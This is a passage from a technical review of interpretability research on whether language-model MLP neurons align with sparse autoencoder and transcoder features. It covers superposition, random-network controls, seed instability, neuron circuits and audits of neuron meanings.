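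Transcoder features and neurons each have a direction that they read from the MLP's input and a direction that they write to its output. For a gated neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski take the reading direction to be the sum or the difference of its two incoming weight vectors, depending on the sign of the neuron's value. They call a feature a neuron feature if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

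Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At 0.7, about half of the feature direction's squared length lies along the neuron's direction. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer and 2,560 channels, a random direction has a similarity of only about 0.08 with the closest neuron, so chance alone would not produce values near 0.7.

The table gives averages over the second half of each model's layers, with a threshold of 0.7.

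| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary | Neuron features among active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. In the first half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, neuron features make up only 22 percent of active features.

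The percentage of features that are neuron features depends heavily on dictionary size, and it can be low even when the dictionary covers nearly all of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features made up 25 percent of the dictionary with about 32,000 features, but only 1.1 percent of the one with about a million. Yet the share of the layer's neurons whose output direction matched some feature was higher in the larger dictionary, at 93 percent compared with 78 percent.

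They also trained ordinary SAEs on the output of the same layer. In these, 4.39 percent of the features had a similarity above 0.5 with a single neuron's output direction, and these features accounted for 19.2 percent of activity. This is less alignment than in the transcoders, even though the threshold for the SAEs was lower. But the dictionary has 262,144 features, so 4.39 percent is about 11,500, slightly more than the number of neurons in the layer.

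A neuron whose direction matches a feature's is not necessarily monosemantic. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were typically active only about a third as often as their neurons, so a feature may capture only part of what its neuron responds to.

### Why the residual stream is a poor test

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 channels. They scored each direction by having one language model describe what activated it and another use that description to predict its activity on further text. In early layers, SAE directions scored far higher than individual channels, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one,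 perhaps because automated descriptions work less well for features that mainly affect the output.

Individual channels were no more interpretable than random directions. This fits the architecture, which does not treat channels differently from other directions. However, some channels have unusually large values in models trained with Adam.

But we can learn little about MLP neurons from misalignment with channels. Suppose that a neuron is active only on French text and adds the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to a stream with four channels. An SAE that recovers this direction has a feature spread evenly over all four channels, even though the feature corresponds to a single neuron. The stream also contains word embeddings, the outputs of attention heads and the contributions of every earlier MLP, so a direction in it need not come from any one layer's neurons. To compare features with neurons,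 we have to use the neurons' output vectors, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did.

### Four explanations of misalignment

At least four explanations are possible when a feature in an MLP layer does not match a neuron. They lead to different predictions, and more than one can be true of the same layer.

| Explanation | Neurons that carry the feature | Effect of retraining or enlarging the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
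| The layer has more features than neurons | Several, which also carry unrelated features | Further features appear and recur in every run |
| The features are rotated within the layer | Many, with no neuron favored | Recurring features stop at about the number of neurons |
| Several related neurons share the concept | A few with similar roles | The same combination recurs |
| The direction is an artifact of the SAE | No consistent set | The direction changes from run to run |

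Two-word phrases such as "social security" are good candidates for superposition because there are far more of them than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such phrases in Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they selected the most predictive transcoder feature and the most predictive neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of the features and none of the neurons. The result depended on how they trained the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the text contained the phrase for 21.7 percent of the features from one kind of transcoder and 2.6 percent from another, though both kinds predicted the phrases about equally well.

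Larger dictionaries contain more features, but some of the additional ones are finer divisions of features found in smaller dictionaries. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three base64 features, including one for letters and one for digits. We can't infer from this growth how many features the model itself uses.

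SAEs can also find readable directions without having more features than dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries for the residual stream were about equally interpretable when they had fewer directions than the stream had channels. When the team applied SAEs to MLP layers, many features never became active, and sometimes the remaining features no longer outnumbered the neurons. Many of these remaining features were still more interpretable than neurons. We would expect this if some features are rotated or spread over several neurons, though a small dictionary could also pick out a few of the many features in superposition. A random rotation of the whole layer would leave almost no neuron features, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found thousands.

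They also give an example of a concept shared by related neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to color words, and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One transcoder feature that responds specifically to "red" writes a direction close to

0.68·(red or transparent) + 0.38·(color words) + 0.15·(rid, rig, rip) + 0.09·(the letter R),

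where each phrase stands for the output direction of one neuron. This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. Together the neurons identify the concept more precisely than any of them does separately. It is a single case, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as preliminary.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable SAE features require a trained model. They compared Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings.

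A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well each description identified the tokens that activated its feature. In many settings, scores were similar for random and trained models, while a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred scored near chance. An interpretable direction that matches no neuron therefore does not by itself show that training put a feature there.

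Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features that responded to single tokens, but they could not interpret most of the others. They concluded that training creates structure beyond what is in the text. Heap and colleagues likewise found a larger gap between trained and random models among the smallest models they tested.

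The directions an SAE finds in a random network may also describe real structure in the activations. Particular words and topics are rare in text, and a random network may preserve this sparsity or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues showed in toy models that both are plausible. The structure would then come from the text and the architecture, not from training the network.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

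SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs twice, once to maximize the average cosine similarity of the encoder directions and once to maximize that of the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

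Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with longer training and with an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and less with larger dictionaries or more active features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match fell from 91.8 percent with 512 features to 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. The largest of these SAEs also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, which may explain part of the drop.

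Paulo and Belrose found good descriptions for many features that appeared in only one run, so these features are not necessarily meaningless, and a single SAE may miss real ones. They regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features rarely recur individually, but they lie in subspaces that do. For example, if two neurons span a plane and the activations spread evenly in every direction within it, one SAE might describe the plane with directions along the neurons, and another with directions at 45 degrees to them. Both would have found the same plane, so the second SAE's misalignment with the neurons would not be evidence about the model.

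Some directions may still be errors. *Aligned Training* (2026) computes the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column. If an activation is α times the decoder column, an encoder without biases must return α, so the dot product should be 1. In practice the dot products fall into two groups, and *Aligned Training* conjectures that features with values near or below zero are artifacts. The dot products correlate only moderately (0.32) with automated measures of readability.

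Features that recur across training seeds are often ones that match individual neurons ("neuron features"). In Shabalin and Piotrowski's SAEs for MLP outputs, 83.4 percent of neuron features reappeared with another seed, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. In their TopK transcoders, the other features stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48, while neuron features kept almost no similarity to theirs.

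They also compared how the MLP and a transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3, both with all features and with only the neuron features, and fell to about 0.05 with only the other features. The other features therefore contributed little to the similarity, although the test covers only small changes.

JumpReLU transcoders complicate this account. In one with 262,144 features, about 67,000 appeared again when training was repeated with a different seed, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain why. Most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons.

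Initialization can also change how closely features align with neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder near the neurons' reading directions, 92 percent of its features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start. Training reached the same loss either way. Many dictionaries thus describe the layer about equally well but differ greatly in how closely they align with its neurons.

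### Inferring a training bias from a dictionary

Some features that are not aligned with individual neurons are unlikely to be artifacts. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and a second model, trained from different starting weights, had a feature whose activity correlated with the Arabic feature's at 0.91. Training therefore does not always give each feature its own neuron.

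SAE directions that lie far from neurons do not show that training has no bias toward individual neurons. If a layer with 512 neurons uses thousands of features, it cannot give each feature its own neuron, so the misalignment is not evidence of what training would do with enough neurons. It counts against an implicit bias toward neurons only if an aligned solution would have fit the data just as well, which cannot be determined from an SAE.

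Alignment between SAE directions and neurons need not come from training the model. SAEs favor directions along which activations are usually small and occasionally large, and gated neurons can have such activations before training. With random weights, the two sums that a gated neuron multiplies are roughly independent Gaussians. If the gate applies a ReLU to one of them, the product has a kurtosis of 18, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. An SAE or transcoder might therefore recover some neurons even from an untrained layer, and measuring alignment there would show how much training adds.

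The differences between layers suggest that training helps align features with individual neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up almost none of the active features in the earliest layers but more than half in later ones. Every layer has the same kind of gated neuron, so the activation function alone cannot explain the increase, though the different inputs to later layers may also contribute.

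## Tests of the neuron basis in trained networks

The most direct way to test whether neurons are special is to measure a property along the neuron axes, apply a random rotation to the layer's activation vectors, and repeat the measurement along the new axes. If we rotate the next layer's weights to match, the rest of the model receives the same numbers, so any difference between the two measurements must come from the change of axes. Each new axis is a random direction in the original space, so many researchers skip the rotation and compare neurons with a sample of random directions.

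Neurons can score better than random directions even if each neuron doesn't represent a single feature. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and every feature direction lies halfway between two neuron axes. Each unit-length feature direction then has an L1 norm of 1.41, compared with 1 for a direction along a single neuron. A random rotation raises both norms to about 80. Comparing the norms before and after rotation easily distinguishes either layout from a random one, but barely distinguishes the two layouts from each other. Neurons can also score better than random directions but worse than another set of axes.

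### Image networks

In the earliest well-known comparison, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image networks, and did the same for random combinations of neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts that the neurons did not seem more interpretable than the combinations. However, the researchers judged this by looking at the top images, which is a weak test. The images that most strongly activate any neuron or combination have something in common in the network's representation, so they may well look alike.

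Bau and colleagues (2017) used labels instead of visual judgment. People had marked the regions of each image that showed certain objects, parts, materials and colors. A unit counted as a detector if the region where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions marked for one of those concepts. Bau and colleagues then rotated a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. As the rotation increased, fewer distinct concepts matched single units, even though the layer still held the same information.

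Researchers usually trained AlexNet with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which is rotation-equivariant. If this network was trained that way, the optimizer did not single out the neuron axes. The architecture more likely did, because it applies a ReLU to each unit separately.

Other axes may still explain AlexNet better than its neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the network's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components explained the network more completely, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. This doesn't contradict Bau and colleagues, because principal components, unlike random directions, are fitted to the data.

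The advantage of principal components may be limited to the leading ones. In a language model, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* found that about the first 30 of 2,048 components were highly interpretable, while the rest were not noticeably better than neurons. Features from a learned sparse dictionary scored higher than either neurons or random directions. These features had an extra advantage because each included a negative bias and a ReLU, which set weak activations to zero. They still scored higher when the bias was removed.

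The same problem affects comparisons between neurons and random directions. A neuron's nonlinear function sets many of its responses to zero or shrinks them, while a rotated coordinate is a sum over thousands of neurons and is almost never zero. An observer might find the neuron easier to describe for that reason alone.

Khosla and colleagues (2024) compared separately trained networks instead of interpreting their neurons. If each network's features were oriented randomly relative to its neurons, pairing single neurons across two networks would work no better than pairing neurons with rotated axes. They found that the networks shared axes, which also partly matched those of neurons in the brain. Shared axes are strong evidence against random orientation, but a shared axis may not correspond to a single feature, since two networks could each have a neuron that mixes the same two properties.

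### Neurons and SAE features as parts of circuits

In 2026, several groups applied related tests to language models. Arora and colleagues asked how many units it takes to reproduce a model's behavior on a simple grammatical task. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model must prefer "have" to "has". For each of the benchmark's four sentence templates, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

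To test a circuit C, they froze every unit outside it at its average value and measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They then computed

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all the candidate units frozen. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. They also did the reverse, freezing the circuit and leaving everything else intact. The same ratio should then be close to 0.

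In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output channels, the coordinates of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Researchers had often used these output channels in earlier comparisons that they described as tests of neurons. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons (the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two) gave nearly perfect scores in both directions. SAE circuits needed about as many features.

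The method for choosing units affected the comparison. With integrated gradients, a standard technique that averages slopes at several points between two inputs, neurons did somewhat worse than SAE features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers for a given input and needs only one backward pass through the network. RelP improved the neuron circuits considerably but the circuits from MLP-output SAEs only slightly. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

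Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons outperform output channels because the nonlinear function privileges the neuron basis. The comparison is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the basis because it also reduces the number of coordinates. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B combines 14,336 neuron values into only 4,096 output channels.

A cleaner test would build circuits from randomly rotated neuron values. For a linear effect, neuron i contributes the change in its value, Δhᵢ, multiplied by the effect gᵢ of a unit change. Rotation preserves the total effect, the dot product Δh·g, but changes how it is divided among the coordinates. For example, if only one neuron changes and only that neuron has an effect, a circuit of one neuron is enough. After a random rotation, recovering 90 percent of the same effect takes about 6,400 of the layer's 14,336 coordinates.

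Small circuits can also contain neurons with no clear meaning. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the "state" group could alter the model's top answer.

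In a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron often made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. That neuron has a consistent role in this task, but the experiment doesn't show what it does elsewhere, or what most of the other 234 neurons in the Texas circuit represent. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many positions. They acknowledge that full circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

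Neurons have a practical advantage over SAE features as units for circuits, whether or not the model's features align with neurons. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so part of the model's behavior may pass through an error term that has no interpretation. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them introduces no error term.

### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated neurons and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

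Random axes provide a baseline for this result. Values along them are roughly Gaussian, so the largest 7.8 percent by absolute value hold about 38 percent of the vector's squared length. If the largest 320 entries in the neuron basis, also 7.8 percent, hold most of the squared length, the neuron basis is much sparser than a random one.

But a layer can have this property before training. If we again approximate untrained gated neurons by products of independent Gaussians, with a ReLU on one factor, the largest 7.8 percent of neurons account for about 79 percent of the squared length. Real gates are smoother than a ReLU, and squared length does not translate directly into loss. Still, a large part of the sparsity in the neuron basis could come from the gating function alone.

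A post by inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous author whose identity and experience are unknown, extends the loss measurement to 23 open models. Its results need replication more than most, but the method is simple enough to repeat. With the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, the pattern in Gemma 3 holds in all four families of dense models (those without experts) that inneratom-ai tested: larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

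| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share fits the idea that neurons in larger models are more specialized, but explaining a single prediction still requires examining more neurons because their number rises. The percentage limit on the loss may exaggerate this rise in number. Larger models have lower losses, so a 2.9 percent increase allows them less additional error in absolute terms.

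The 92.2 percent figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12 percent for the same loss.

In the post, inneratom-ai also checked whether the router makes neurons in experts look selective. These neurons' strongest activations tend to fall on only a few distinct tokens, which could partly reflect the tokens the router sends to each expert. If an expert receives mostly punctuation, every neuron in it will look like a punctuation neuron. inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and in two mixture-of-experts models the neurons looked almost as selective. The router's sorting therefore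 produced much of the effect in those models. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Rotating the neurons within each expert would be a good control because the rotated directions would be measured on exactly the same tokens.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

Sparsity and having a single meaning are separate properties of a neuron. Each gated neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of these poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The estimates are similar for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters.

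Earlier audits rated neurons as far less interpretable. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 on their scale, and Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference cannot be attributed to the models alone. Bricken and colleagues scored whole neurons across the full range of activation, while the 90 percent estimate counts poles and gives more weight to strong activations. The tools for describing neurons have also improved.

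Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a substantial difference. If a tenth of poles lack a single main function, and the failures are independent, 19 percent of neurons have at least one such pole. The remaining neurons may still have two functions, one for each sign. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama whose negative values mark plural subjects in English. Its positive values appear, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". This neuron mixes two features, even though each of its poles might have one clear function.

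Even a neuron's activations of the same sign can have different causes. In a gated neuron, the gate's input and the second weighted sum can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, show that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. A positive activation can come from two positive numbers or from two negative ones. With the usual smooth gate, SiLU, a negative input gives an output no lower than about −0.28, so two negative numbers usually produce a weak activation, which an audit of strong activations will mostly miss.

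How many jobs a neuron has also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to the technology of the period. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat". The analysis tool missed this connection because it used only earlier text. During training, another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and regards the final responses as related, though someone who saw only the trained neuron might count two jobs.

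Cammarata says that the percentage changes with these choices and treats it as a rough indication. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser criterion than having one main job. Mixing rotated directions into the audit, without telling the raters which were which, would help. A generous definition of "one job" would then raise the scores of both neurons and rotated directions, and only the difference between them would count in favor of neurons.

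Tigges and colleagues tried to rely less on human judgment by grouping a neuron's activations according to their circuits. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected, and called each group of similar circuits a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all the causal effect. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

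They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it. Given a description, a judge could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token at high activation. Replacing the neuron with this simulation repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it. The researchers also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

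These tests make the descriptions more credible than labels alone would, but some are stricter than others. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "technical writing" would rule out most of it. The simulation is more demanding because it must predict the strength of each activation, but it covers only the range where neurons are easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which supports concentrating on that range.

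### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. They used the J-lens to interpret each neuron's output vector, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

This differs from the share of neurons with one job. For example, the Llama neuron that promotes "John" responds to unrelated inputs but has only that one effect. It promotes "John" through its negative activations, and an automated description of when it fires did not mention "John".

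A low rate of unrelated pairs among neurons would be stronger evidence for the neuron basis if random directions had a higher rate, but they might not. A random direction in neuron space writes a weighted sum of thousands of neurons' output vectors, and a reader might find no clear concept in that sum, let alone two. A useful comparison would therefore also count how often neurons and random directions contribute at least one recognizable concept.

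Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This suggests that layers share a set of meaningful directions in the residual stream, but those directions need not be the stream's channels. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so its storage was distributed but interpretable.

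In a second study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety work. Neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Only some neurons need to match the concepts an auditor cares about for them to be useful in this way, because the researchers could choose neurons from the whole model.

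### The choice of text

All of these results depend on the text that researchers feed to the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the findings of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues are based on. The post lists kinds of text that might give different results, including gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It reports no measurements, so it does not show that neurons are less readable on such text.

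This possibility is serious because a neuron's second function may be rare. If it occurs once in a million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain about 10,000 cases, but a researcher who looks only at the strongest activations would still miss them if the second function produced weaker activations than the main one. Shone and Dunlap write that researchers had moved away from neurons partly because of a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

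Testing rotated directions on the same text removes part of the problem, because if narrow text makes everything look simple, random directions will look simple too. But this comparison doesn't show whether neurons would have the same advantage on unusual text, which often matters most to someone looking for hidden behavior.

### Superposition between layers but not in them

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer compresses features by superposition in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. If she is right, readable neurons are less surprising. Her claim is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, so it does not rely on their having spare neurons.

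She first argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would use up capacity, and she doubts that this would be worthwhile. She also argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each all write to a stream with 4,096 channels, which is 112 neurons per channel before counting the attention heads.

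Linsefors also cites VPD, a method that divides a model's parameters into subcomponents. It produced fewer active MLP subcomponents than there were MLP neurons. If each subcomponent carries out one function, the layers have enough neurons for each function to have its own. But the functions may not be arranged that way, because a subcomponent could involve several neurons, and a layer with no superposition could still have all its features at an angle to the neuron axes.

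In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take the opposite view of neurons. They describe the neuron basis as polysemantic, with each neuron contributing to several features depending on context. But they agree with Linsefors about the residual stream. They argue that even with a perfect set of features, the connections between features would have to pass through the narrow stream, so some features would appear strongly connected through connections that are useless or harmful. Readable neurons alone would therefore not make a model's weights readable.

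Part of this disagreement is about what to call a feature. If a model recognizes "social security" through a combination of neurons with broader meanings, each neuron may be readable even though no single neuron represents the phrase. Someone who counts every such phrase as a feature will find more features than neurons and call it superposition, while someone who counts only the broader properties may find no superposition. The distributed but readable facts in Llama can be described either way.

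### Separating readability from its cause

The 2026 results differ in how much they reveal about the axes themselves.

| Result | What neurons were compared with | Evidence about the neuron axes |
|---|---|---|
| Small circuits (Arora and colleagues) | MLP output channels and SAE features | Indirect, because the channels are not rotated neurons |
| Modes (Tigges and colleagues) | Random directions | Direct |
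| 92.2 percent removed (Tigges and colleagues) | The intact model | None without a rotated control |
| Shares in 23 models (inneratom-ai) | Models of other sizes | None without a rotated control |
| 90 percent with one job (Cammarata) | Earlier audits of neurons | Weak, because the methods differ |
| 1 percent with unrelated outputs (Shone and Dunlap) | The same neurons' inputs | Weak without random output directions |

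The random-direction baselines in Tigges and colleagues' study test most directly whether training favors individual neurons, because they are part of its analysis of what neurons compute. The study's main figures describe only neurons. The small number of modes would be a property of the neuron basis only if random directions divided into clearly more modes or had no consistent causal role. If random directions had equally few modes, the text or the grouping method would be a more likely explanation.

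Even when neurons differ greatly from random directions, researchers need to compare the trained network with an untrained one to tell whether training caused the difference. In the calculation above, an untrained gated layer was already much sparser along its neuron axes than along random ones. A trained layer would have to show a larger gap before any of it could be attributed to training. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAE results with those from randomized models, and the same control would be useful for tests of neurons.

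The best evidence about causes comes from changing how a network is built or trained. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, after making ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100 percent. The choice of threshold can't easily explain a change that large. The result suggests that problems with the architecture, not a shortage of neurons, made the original neurons hard to interpret.

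Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had several specialized neurons. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues behaved differently when they had too few neurons, but their artificial features had no broader categories, whereas images and text do.

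The optimizer could also play a role. Adam treats each weight separately, which could in principle help align features with neurons, though the rotation test on AlexNet suggests that this is not necessary in image networks. A language model trained with Muon would be a useful test, because Muon's updates rotate with the weight matrices. Cammarata mentions Kimi K3 among the very large models with similar results, and its developer, Moonshot AI, trained the earlier Kimi K2 with a version of Muon.

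If Moonshot trained K3 in the same way, its readable neurons would be evidence that language models don't need Adam for features to align with neurons either. The parameters that Muon leaves to Adam mostly belong to words or channels, not to neurons. In a gated MLP without biases, all of a neuron's parameters are in weight matrices, which Muon would train. Only the gating function, through its effect on the gradients, would then distinguish a neuron axis from a rotated one during training.

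A comparison between K3 and a model trained with Adam would still be weak, because the two would also differ in size, data and architecture. Training the same small transformer with each optimizer would be more informative, provided researchers measured both neurons and rotated directions before and after training.
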